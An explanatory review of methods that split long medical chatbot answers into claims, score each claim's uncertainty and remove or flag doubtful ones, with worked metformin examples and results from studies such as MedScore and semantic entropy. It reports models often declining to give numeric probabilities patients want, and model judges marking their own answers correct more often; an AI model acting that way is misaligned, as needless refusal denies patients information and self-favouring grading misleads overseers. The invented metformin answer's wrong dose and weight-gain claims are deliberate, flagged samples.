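# Claim-level uncertainty and partial abstention in long-form medical answers

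## Why check a medical answer claim by claim

Patients ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about symptoms and prescriptions, and clinicians ask them for summaries, diagnoses and treatment plans. The reply is usually a *long-form answer*, which is several sentences of free text rather than a choice among options or a short phrase. Such an answer may contain twenty statements, eighteen right and two wrong. Researchers have built methods that split the answer into statements, estimate how doubtful each one is, and remove, soften or flag the doubtful ones, so the reader still gets the rest.

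Suppose someone who has just started on metformin, a diabetes drug, asks a chatbot what to know about it and gets this invented answer:

> Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. It works mainly by reducing the glucose that the liver releases. Nausea and diarrhoea often occur in the first weeks, and taking the tablets with food eases them. On its own, metformin rarely causes low blood sugar. Most people gain weight on it. Years of use can lower vitamin B12. The dose can go up to 5 grams a day. Heavy drinking raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. People with severe kidney disease should not take it.

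Eight of the answer's ten statements are true. The other two are wrong, because metformin does not make most people gain weight and 5 grams is roughly twice the usual daily maximum. A reader cannot tell from the wording which two are wrong.

Each of the ten is a *claim*, a statement from an answer that a reader can judge true or false without the rest of the answer. The sentence about nausea contains two claims. The last claim is also a *qualifier*, which is a claim that restricts when another claim holds. It restricts the claim that metformin is a common first drug by excluding people whose kidneys are failing.

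### How right and wrong end up in one answer

Some claims in a long medical answer are harder for a language model to get right than others. The maximum dose of metformin, for example, appears in fewer texts than what the drug is for, and a small error in the number makes the claim false. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested how models answer patients' questions about scan reports. The models got 98.1% of the purely factual items right, such as what a term means or where a structure lies, but did worse when they had to interpret the findings. A patient who asks about a report normally wants both facts and interpretation, so a single reply will mix more reliable statements with less reliable ones.

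A wrong claim can also make the conclusions drawn from it wrong. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of treatment advice for acute stroke, reports as one of its failures an answer that would mostly have passed inspection. The model picked out the relevant details of the case, but then relied on invented content to reach a wrong recommendation.

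Physicians who grade long medical answers already assess individual passages. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, gave models case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had physicians mark up the replies. The physicians highlighted the incorrect passage, chose an error type from a menu, and rated the risk from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). In one reply, they highlighted "irregular pulse", which the model had inaccurately reported among the emergency department findings. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the marking method does not depend on the model.

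### Why one number for the whole answer is too coarse

A *confidence score* is a number attached to a claim, and it is higher when the claim is thought more likely to be true. The score need not be a probability, because only the order of the scores matters when deciding which claims to drop first.

One could instead attach such a number to the whole answer, and there are two obvious ways to define it. The first is the probability that every claim in the answer is true, which falls quickly as answers get longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, a twenty-claim answer is entirely right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Even at 99% per claim, the probability is only 0.82. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since two claims may rest on the same mistaken premise, and such clustering would raise both figures. Still, in the 95% case, a system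 that refused whenever an answer was more likely than not to contain an error would refuse every twenty-claim answer to avoid an average of one false claim in each.

The other way is to average over the claims, but very different answers can get the same average. Ten claims at 0.90 each average 0.90, and so do nine claims at 0.99 and one at 0.09. The obvious remedy for the second answer is to remove or check the one bad claim, but the average hides that claim.

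### What removal gains and what it costs

*Whole-answer abstention* is declining to answer the question. *Partial abstention* is giving the answer with its doubtful claims removed, softened or marked. When claims are removed, the basic measure of loss is *retention*, the share of the answer's claims that are kept, and the measure of benefit is the error rate among the kept claims. If an answer has *n* claims, *k* of them are kept, and *f* of those are false, then retention is *k/n* and the error rate is *f/k*.

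For the metformin answer, with its ten claims and two errors, the options look like this:

| Policy | Claims kept | False claims kept | Error among kept claims | True claims lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 of 8 | 100% |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | nothing to count | 8 of 8 | 0% |
| Remove three, catching both errors | 7 | 0 | 0% | 1 of 8 | 70% |
| Remove three, catching one error | 7 | 1 | 14% | 2 of 8 | 70% |
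| Remove three, catching neither | 7 | 2 | 29% | 3 of 8 | 70% |

The last three rows have the same retention but differ in how well the score picked the three claims to remove. A poor score can leave the answer with a higher share of errors than it started with. Removing three claims at random would catch both errors one time in fifteen, one error seven times in fifteen, and neither seven times in fifteen. That leaves an expected 1.4 false claims among the remaining seven, or 20%, the same share as before. Removing claims therefore helps only to the extent that the score identifies false claims better than chance.

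The table also counts all claims equally, though some matter more than others. A filter that catches the weight claim but misses the dose claim falls in the 14% row with the dangerous error still in the answer. Among the true claims, the sentence about the liver is dispensable, but losing the kidney warning could make an accurate answer misleading. A filter also can't add information the model left out. In the stroke study, the standalone models had a mean omission rate of 38.5%, higher than their 33.6% mean rate of invented content. Combining several cooperating models reduced these rates to 24.5% and 20.6%.

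### Directing scarce attention

The usual safeguard for medical language models is a clinician who reads the output before anyone acts on it. This works when there is little to read, but a clinician who oversees fifty answers a day, each with twenty claims, has a thousand claims to check and can't tell from the fluent prose which to check first. A coherent and authoritative tone can also give clinicians a false sense of security, according to *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Patients are in a worse position than clinicians. Kim and colleagues point out that people often know enough about other subjects to check for a model's mistakes, but a patient may have no way to judge medical advice.

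If a score ranked the 150 most doubtful of those thousand statements first, and most of the errors were among them, the clinician could find most of the errors by checking only those 150. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes clinicians as needing from these systems either a recommendation that deserves high confidence or a signal that further expert input is necessary.

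Some evidence suggests that clinicians already follow only parts of a model's advice. In the cluster-randomized trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a model raised red alerts when it classified the documented information as incorrect or harmful, and an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the resulting outputs. The panel rated 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% "mostly" so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians most often followed the advice partly (57.3% of encounters); they followed it fully in 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel found their decisions clinically justified in only 28.4% of encounters. That figure covers all three responses, so it doesn't show how well clinicians chose which parts to follow, but it gives little reason to think they choose well without help.

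All of this depends on the score identifying the errors, and the score that is easiest to get, the model's own stated confidence, looks weak. In the radiology test, the model reported high confidence for most of the safety-critical errors. A reviewer who looked only at the low-confidence statements would have missed those errors, and being directed to those statements might well have made the reviewer read the rest less carefully.

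### When refusing is the only alternative

Abstention is an old idea in machine learning, where it is called classification with a reject option. The classifier may return no label when its confidence is low. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention by language models in healthcare, distinguishes two reasons for it. In *uncertainty-driven* abstention, the model withholds a response because its confidence is low, as when it cannot settle the right dose for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. In *safety-driven* abstention, it declines because the information could lead to harm even if accurate, as when someone asks for the lethal dose of a sedative. Claim-level scoring addresses only the first kind, because an accurate account of a lethal dose would get a high confidence score and pass through the filter.

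Most tests of medical abstention give the model a single decision, to answer or not. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built one such test, MedAbstain, from two sets of multiple-choice questions: MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private question bank. They had GPT-4.1-mini find the fact most needed to reach the right answer and rewrite the question without it. In some versions they also added an option to abstain. For 50 of the questions, human annotators judged whether a clinician facing the altered version would defer, ask for more information or order further tests. The annotators thought abstention was right for 38 of the 49 altered questions with a usable judgement. The models tested, from Alibaba's Qwen family, abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 others that they should have answered. Their abstentions were usually right,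 but they failed to abstain in 87% of the cases where they should have.

Abstention was erratic in the larger runs. On MedQA, the four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, never abstained in any condition. This may be partly because the basic prompt told the model to make its best effort and select the correct answer. With step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 60% of the unaltered questions when given the option, and the share it answered correctly fell from 53% to 27%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut its abstention rate to 17%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not describe current models.

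In a second benchmark, MedQAbstain, the right response is less open to dispute. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from existing medical questions and added "I abstain", which they framed as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Every remaining medical option is therefore wrong. The models rarely abstained, even when the question was hidden and only the options were visible.

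Medical models do sometimes hold back. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, a study of how models put numbers on words like "rare" or "likely", the models frequently declined to give any number, although earlier research had found that patients prefer to have one. They declined more often when the wording was anxious or the condition was severe. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found no significant correlation between how often a model abstained and how accurate it was. These results suggest that whether a model refuses depends on the format, prompt and tone of the question at least as much as on the model's accuracy.

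That is one reason to have a separate procedure, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. According to *When silence is safer*, most abstention mechanisms in healthcare already use auxiliary tools for this decision. The other reason is specific to free text. Multiple choice forces an all-or-nothing decision, and Machcha and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work. In a long-form answer, a missing fact usually makes some claims uncertain without affecting others. If the metformin patient never mentions kidney function, nobody can determine the right dose, but the drug's effect on the liver's glucose output is no less certain.

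A model first writes its answer, and a second program, often another language model, splits the text into claims. A scoring method then gives each claim a confidence score, for example by asking the question many times and measuring how much the replies differ in meaning (semantic entropy). Researchers compare the scores with labels from physicians or a trusted reference to check whether the low-scoring claims are the wrong ones. They then set a threshold, either by judgement or by conformal filtering, which uses labelled past answers to choose a cut-off so that a stated error rate holds. Claims above the threshold stay as they are. The system deletes claims below it, rewrites them more cautiously, or leaves them in place with a warning, and then joins what is left into a readable answer.

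## Splitting an answer into claims and labelling them true or false

Many programs that split answers into claims follow FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 for checking model-written biographies. A language model breaks each sentence into short statements, and a second step compares each statement with Wikipedia. The text's *factuality score* is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. Biographies suit this method because a sentence like "Michael Collins was a pilot" is already a claim.

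Medical answers need more work. Suppose a chatbot adds this invented sentence to the metformin answer:

> I'm sorry you feel so sick, but it usually passes within weeks, so take it with food, and if your kidneys get worse your doctor may lower the dose.

The splitter first looks for the parts that someone could check, which here means everything after the apology. It then replaces the pronouns. "It" stands for the nausea the first time and for metformin the second time, and the sentence names neither. Next it attaches the context that each statement needs to stand alone. The nausea passes within weeks in people who have just started the drug, and the doctor may lower the dose if kidney function falls. Advice has to become an assertion, so "take it with food" turns into a statement about what food does. Finally, the splitter drops the apology, which no medical source could confirm. Three claims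 remain:

- Nausea from metformin usually passes within weeks of starting the drug.
- Taking metformin with food eases nausea.
- If a patient's kidney function falls, the doctor may need to lower the metformin dose.

### Why medical text resists splitting

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran FActScore's prompt on medical answers and sorted the unusable claims by fault. *Incorrectly structured* claims include advice such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain", which is neither true nor false and is unlikely to appear in that form in a textbook.

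Hypotheticals cause several faults at once. One answer in Huang and colleagues' data contained the statement that if the tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist. The splitter returned "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The researchers call the first two claims *hallucinated* because the answer raised them only as possibilities. The third is *incomplete*, because it has lost its condition, and *context-dependent*, because a reader who sees only the claim can't tell who "they" are.

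Other statements are specific to one patient. "You are experiencing pain" and "I spoke with your doctor" are *unverifiable*, since no medical source could contain them. Sentences that mix a patient's circumstances with a general rule are harder to label. One answer told a patient who had received the primary tetanus shots as a child that immunoglobulin, an injection of ready-made antibodies, was unnecessary. The usual solution is to replace "you" with a description such as "people who had their primary tetanus shots in childhood". A checker can then test the rule, but not whether it fits the patient who asked, so a dose that suits most adults could be labelled true even if it would harm this patient.

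Two more faults concern the list of claims as a whole. A *redundant* claim repeats another with a small change, so one fact counts twice. An *omitted* claim appears in the answer but not on the list, so a reviewer who reads only the list won't notice the omission.

### How much the splitter changes the result

Huang and colleagues wrote a new splitting prompt, MedScore, to avoid these faults. It gives GPT-4o-mini the whole answer along with the sentence to split. The instructions are to keep conditions, turn advice into declarative statements, and return "No verifiable claim" for sentences of pure sympathy or narrative. GPT-4o drafted the eight worked examples that follow, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

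They tested it on two data sets. AskDocsAI has 300 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. Llama 3.1 405B rewrote each doctor's reply in plainer, warmer language, with instructions to add no clinical content. PUMA has 10,067 answers to 3,195 health questions on Yahoo! Answers, often short and full of slang. The comparison methods were FActScore and VeriScore, whose authors trained a model to extract only verifiable claims. The results on AskDocsAI were:

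| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims found | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Valid claims in three hand-checked answers | 14 of 75 (19%) | 28 of 39 (72%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Factuality score, GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| Factuality score, OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | 84% | 95% | 94% |
| Factuality score, doctor's original reply | 81% | 93% | 94% |
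| Factuality score, retrieved medical texts | 45% | 63% | 65% |

Factuality scores for the same collection of answers range from 32% to 95%. With GPT-4o as the checker, replacing FActScore's splitter with MedScore's more than doubles the score. This is partly because the checking prompt requires the model to output "False" whenever it cannot verify a claim, so "Your concerns are about tetanus" counts as a medical error. FActScore's claims scored much higher when the checker was OpenBioLLM, an open model specialised in medicine, because it accepted most of the invalid claims.

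VeriScore produced the cleanest claims but very few of them. It found nothing to check in 44 of the 300 answers, although every answer is a rewritten doctor's reply and should contain at least one medical claim. Its averages leave out those 44. Omissions are worse for a filter than for a measurement, because a claim that the splitter misses never gets a confidence score. Huang and colleagues also tried filtering a longer list by running MedScore's claims through Core, a program that removes redundant and unfaithful claims. Core discarded about 40% of them, but the valid share in the hand-checked answers only rose from 72% to 73%.

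The valid shares call for some caution because they come from only three answers, labelled by two of the authors, and the team had developed its prompt on AskDocsAI. On PUMA, where the prompt was unchanged, MedScore found no claims in 10% of answers and VeriScore found none in 54%. MedScore was right to find none in some of these, such as an answer consisting of the single word "powder". The ordering of the three methods by valid share looks believable, but the exact shares could easily change with more answers.

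### Two sentences split badly and well

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a filtering study, prints a model's complete answer about two drugs, amitriptyline and alprazolam. It divides the answer into 21 fragments and labels 19 true and 2 false. Each false fragment ends a sentence that is otherwise right. One sentence calls amitriptyline "a tricyclic antidepressant used to treat depression and certain types of chronic pain", then adds that "it is not used for anxiety disorders". The other lists drowsiness and dizziness as side effects of both drugs, "though confusion is not a typical side effect".

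Here are parts of those two sentences, split in both ways:

| Bad split | What a checker could conclude | Good split | What a checker could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is used to treat chronic pain. | Depends on which drug "it" is and which pain | Amitriptyline is used to treat certain types of chronic pain. | True |
| It is not used for anxiety disorders. | False, perhaps for the wrong drug | Amitriptyline is not used to treat anxiety disorders. | False, if doctors' actual prescribing is the standard |
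| The side effects include drowsiness. | Nothing, without a drug | Amitriptyline can cause drowsiness. Alprazolam can cause drowsiness. | True for both |
| Confusion is not a typical side effect. | Nothing, or true of drugs in general | Confusion is not a typical side effect of amitriptyline. Nor is it one of alprazolam. | False for both |

The badly split anxiety claim may get the right label by accident. A checker who takes "it" to mean alprazolam will also mark the claim false, because alprazolam is an anxiety drug. The confusion claim is more dangerous because a checker with no drug to look up could well let it pass, even though both drugs can cause confusion, particularly in older people.

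Even the good split doesn't settle which standard to check the claims against, and better splitting can't either. In the United States, amitriptyline is approved only for depression, but doctors also prescribe it for pain and sometimes for anxiety. If "used" meant "approved for", the anxiety claim would be true and the pain claim false, the reverse of the printed labels.

The size of the pieces also affects the error rate and retention. Two of the answer's seven sentences are false (29%), and removing them leaves a retention of 71%. If the answer is instead split into 21 fragments, two are false (10%), and removing them leaves a retention of 90%. Five of the 21 fragments, such as the statement that both drugs are medications, contain almost no information and are easy to get right, but each counts as much as the claim about anxiety.

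### Who decides what is true

Each claim needs a label before the list can be used to test a score. Researchers get labels from several sources, and these labels don't all mean the same thing. Physicians may judge the claims directly, or the labels may come from a *reference answer* written by a physician or a model, or from retrieved sources such as textbooks and journal abstracts.

Direct judgement by physicians is closest to what a patient would want to know. A physician can accept a true claim that a reference leaves out, and can decline to judge claims outside their specialty. But physicians are expensive, and they don't always agree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark model answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians gave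 the same label 84% of the time.

That figure includes agreement by luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters when most claims are true. If two raters each call 90% of claims true at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. The ten physicians had a mean kappa of 0.61. They judged words that filled a single gap in a flashcard, so agreement on claims from long answers may well be lower.

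A physician can write one reference answer, and a model can then compare any number of claims with it. This takes much less of the physician's time, but "true" now means that the reference answer supports the claim.

A model-written reference answer is even cheaper, but it may be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculating medical scores whose creators used a language model to help produce the reference results. Physicians recalculated 50 of these results. The originals differed from the physicians' results by 73% on average (confidence interval 48% to 99%), and results from a revised procedure differed by 20%. Even the lower end of that interval is a large error for a reference. When one model writes the reference and another writes the answer, both may also have learned the same mistake,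 which will then be labelled true.

Retrieved sources are independent of both, but the search has to find the right passage. Huang and colleagues retrieved five passages per claim from PubMed, the clinical reference StatPearls and medical textbooks. They dropped Wikipedia because the search sometimes returned plots of medical television dramas. As the table above shows, 93% of MedScore's claims passed when the checker had the doctor's original reply and 63% when it had the retrieved passages. The checker wrongly rejected claims mainly because it lacked relevant passages. It also wrongly accepted some vague claims because they resembled many passages. The 93% figure is inflated because the answers are rewrites of the same replies used to check them.

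### MedLFQA and its labels

Noh and colleagues tested their filter partly on MedLFQA, a collection of patients' questions that Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, assembled from four existing sets. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had already adapted it to claim filtering. In their version it has 4,851 questions, slightly fewer than in the original:

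| Question set | Questions | Author of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,047 | GPT-4 |
| K-QA, "silver" part | 876 | GPT-4 |
| K-QA, "golden" part | 201 | Physicians |
| MedicationQA | 627 | Medical experts, according to Jeong and colleagues |
| LiveQA | 100 | Medical experts, according to Jeong and colleagues |

About 81% of the reference answers are therefore model-written, and only the 201 in the golden part of K-QA, or 4%, are described as physicians' answers. To check whether GPT-4 was suitable, Jeong and colleagues had three medical experts from Seoul National University Hospital compare its answers with the golden ones on nine criteria. The experts judged GPT-4's answers better on reasoning, omissions and likelihood of harm. This is a good reason to think the answers are decent overall, but the comparison didn't verify their individual claims, which is necessary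 if they are to be used as references for claim labelling.

To label claims, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer each question, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether the reference answer substantiated each claim. The splitting prompt included worked examples from FActScore, which come from biographies. GPT-4o is a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini that Huang and colleagues tested, but its splits probably have some of the same faults.

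The judging step labelled every claim true or false, but a reference answer can support a claim, contradict it, or not mention it. Claims in the last two groups were both labelled false. Suppose the reference answer on metformin covers what the drug treats, the nausea and the kidney warning, but leaves out vitamin B12. The true claim that years of use can lower B12 would be labelled false, and so would the false claim that the dose can go up to 5 grams. True claims are likely to be mislabelled often, because the reference answers are brief. Jeong and colleagues drew an average of about five statements from each one in HealthSearchQA, while a long answer may contain twenty claims.

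The original MedLFQA measurements don't have this problem. Jeong and colleagues started from the statements in the reference, some marked as essential ("must have") and others as supplementary ("nice to have"). They measured hallucination by counting how many of those statements the model's answer contradicted, so extra material in the answer was not penalized. Cherian and colleagues instead started from the claims in the model's answer. They are fairly open about the result, calling the references "pseudo-ground-truth" and the rejected claims "unsubstantiated". Later readers can easily take "unsubstantiated" to mean "false", but a guarantee set on these labels applies to unsubstantiated claims, some of which may be true.

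Noh and colleagues kept the responses released with the data set, mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a comparison of filters published in 2026 can still depend on answers from models several generations old.

### How well model labellers agree with physicians

Later studies have compared newer models with experts as labellers, and the results depend heavily on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates between 66% and 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. As the calculation above shows, 83% agreement could be barely better than chance if nine in ten claims are true. Agreement also depends on which expert opinion the model is compared with. One model agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

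Models do best when they compare one text with another and don't have to decide whether a claim is medically right. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested whether a jury of ten models could tell if a clinical summary contained a given fact. The jury agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though the confidence intervals overlap. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a model judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims fully, partly or not at all. The model agreed with the two people at kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, and they agreed with each other at 0.85.

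Model labellers agree less with physicians when labelling requires understanding the medicine. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's labels with a physician's on 500 model-written medical texts. Kappa was 0.76 for confidently stated errors and 0.75 for invented entities, but only 0.44 for misread clinical clues and 0.42 for misapplied terms. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study with a similar pattern, in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

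Labelling in MedLFQA means comparing texts, which recent models do well. This suggests that the reference answers are a bigger weakness than the comparison step. But the labeller, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is much older than the models in these tests, and the choice of labeller makes a large difference. On the German questions, the nine models that Philipp and colleagues tested had kappas from 0.33 to 0.69 with the physicians' consensus. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to the 0.71 that an individual physician reached with the other nine physicians.

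Using several models at once helps less reliably than the MedFactEval result implies. Philipp and colleagues' best five-model combination improved on Gemini 3 Flash by 0.001, and *AI Consilium* describes a study that also found limited gains from juries.

Model labellers have biases that a single agreement figure may not show. Philipp and colleagues tested five models on their own answers, and four marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. In MedLFQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled claims from its own answers. A reference answer may reduce this bias but not remove it.

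Models also rarely abstain from judging a claim. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 judgements each. When such a model does the labelling, it labels claims "true" or "false" even where physicians would have abstained.

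## Scoring how uncertain each claim is

Researchers can use labels to test a score after the fact, but a system answering a patient's question has to estimate which claims are doubtful without them, using the model's own behaviour or outside sources. Many methods have the model answer repeatedly, because a model that lacks a fact often fills the gap differently each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly named the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. The researchers call such wrong and arbitrary answers *confabulations*. The term excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception.

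### Semantic entropy

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different replies. Some replies differ only in wording. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely they spread over different meanings, in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten replies in their main experiments.
2. Group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each *entails* the other, which means that neither could be true while the other was false. A second model makes this judgement with the question in view, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
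3. Take the share *p* of replies in each group and compute the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose ten replies about the maximum dose of metformin fall into groups of seven, two and one. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten replies have the same meaning, they form one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten have different meanings, the entropy is 2.30, the highest possible for ten replies.

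Low entropy only shows that the replies agree. If the model gives the same wrong answer, "5 grams", all ten times, the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Asking the question more times doesn't help, because the error comes from what the model learned, not from the sampling.

The version above counts the replies in each group. If the model's provider reveals each reply's probability, the formula can weight the groups by those probabilities instead. Both versions performed about equally well, so the method also works on models that return only text.

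Grouping answers by meaning makes a large difference. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions with sentence-length answers, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every new wording as a new answer.

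Grouping can also go wrong. When one reply dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the grouping step separated them, so the model looked uncertain about a fact it had right. The same problem is more serious in medical answers. "500 mg" and "500 mg twice a day" are different doses, so grouping must be strict for questions about dosing but can be looser for questions about what a drug treats. The method has no general rule for how strict the grouping should be.

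### Turning claims back into questions

Semantic entropy needs replies that all answer the same question. If a model rewrites a whole paragraph ten times, one version may begin with side effects and another with dosing, and comparing them sentence by sentence would mostly measure the order of topics. Farquhar and colleagues solved this problem by working backwards from each claim:

1. A model splits the paragraph into claims.
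2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the answer away.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the method computes semantic entropy over the three new answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty.

For the false claim that the dose of metformin can go up to 5 grams a day, one question might be "What is the maximum daily dose of metformin?", and the new answers might be 2 grams, 2.55 grams and 2 grams. With the original claim added, the four answers form groups of two, one and one, and the entropy is 1.04 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four answers. For the true claim about vitamin B12, three new answers of "B12" would join the original in one group, and the entropy would be 0.

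However, entropy doesn't depend on which group the claim is in. If the claim says 5 grams and all three new answers say 2 grams, the groups have sizes three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. The entropy is the same if the claim says 2 grams and the new answers are 2, 2 and 2.55 grams, even though the model has then mostly confirmed the claim rather than contradicted it three times.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, avoided this. They also turned claims into questions and had the model answer afresh, but they gave any claim that didn't match the new answer the highest possible uncertainty. This method adapted existing scores for short answers to long ones, and it generally worked better than applying those scores to the claims directly. Asking five questions per claim and averaging the results nearly always worked better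 than asking one. The scores still separated true from false claims in long answers less well than they separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions.

### The biography experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their long-form procedure on biographies, which FActScore had also used to test splitting. GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers judged all 150 claims in the texts by hand and found 45 false.

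They compared semantic entropy with two ways of asking GPT-4 to check itself. In the simpler one, they showed it the claim and asked whether it was likely to be true. In the other, they first showed it several regenerated answers, then asked ten times whether the original was true and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the filter removed less than about 20% of them. Beyond that, the set left by the second self-check was slightly more accurate.

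The experiment showed that the method can work on paragraphs, but the experiment was small. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.09, and more if errors in the same biography tend to occur together. Biographies also suit the method unusually well, because a birthplace or an employer is a short answer to an obvious question. The researchers report that writing well-aimed questions was the hardest step and the main source of errors.

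The procedure also needs 400 extra model calls for an answer with twenty claims, 40 to write the questions and 360 to generate short answers. Making that many calls is hardly practical while a patient waits for a chatbot to reply.

### Counting support in resampled answers

A method that takes less computation has the model answer the original question several more times, rather than writing new questions, and checks how many of the new answers support each claim. Researchers often call this *consistency scoring*, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Luq*. A small entailment model compares a sentence from the first answer with each new answer and estimates the probability that the new answer supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Averaging over the new answers gives the sentence's confidence score. A variant that scored claims instead of sentences did better.

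New answers often leave a claim out altogether, and researchers have treated omissions in three ways. Suppose the model answers the metformin question ten more times. Four answers mention that the drug can lower vitamin B12, one denies it, and five don't mention it:

| Method | Treatment of an omission | Score for the B12 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Counts against the claim | 4/10 = 0.4 |
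| Non-contradiction | Counts in favour of the claim | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Contrasted entailment | Ignored | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The real scores use probabilities instead of whole votes, but the treatment of omissions is the same in principle. Zhang and colleagues chose contrasted entailment because they argue that a neutral passage gives little evidence about whether a sentence is true.

Each choice suits a different kind of claim. Non-contradiction gives a high score to an invented detail so obscure that no other answer mentions it. Entailment gives that detail a low score, but it does the same to a true warning that the model includes only occasionally, so a rare but serious side effect could look like an invention. The score partly measures how often the model mentions something rather than whether it is true.

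In tests on biographies, Zhang and colleagues averaged the sentence scores to get an uncertainty score for the whole answer, then compared it with the share of true claims. For all six models, answers with higher uncertainty tended to have a smaller share of true claims, with correlations ranging from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

### A comparison of scorers

Most papers on these methods compare a new score with a few older ones, and each paper uses its own data and its own prompt for splitting answers into claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues at CVS Health compared many scorers under the same conditions in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). They used 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each wrote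 one answer to every request and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every claim by checking it against the matching Wikipedia article.

The table gives the AUROC for each type of scorer, averaged over the five models:

| Scorer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support counting with entailment | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Graph of claims and answers, best version | 0.77 | 0.69 |
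| Claims turned into questions, best version | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Claims turned into questions, semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Best scorer for whole sentences | 0.69 | 0.62 |

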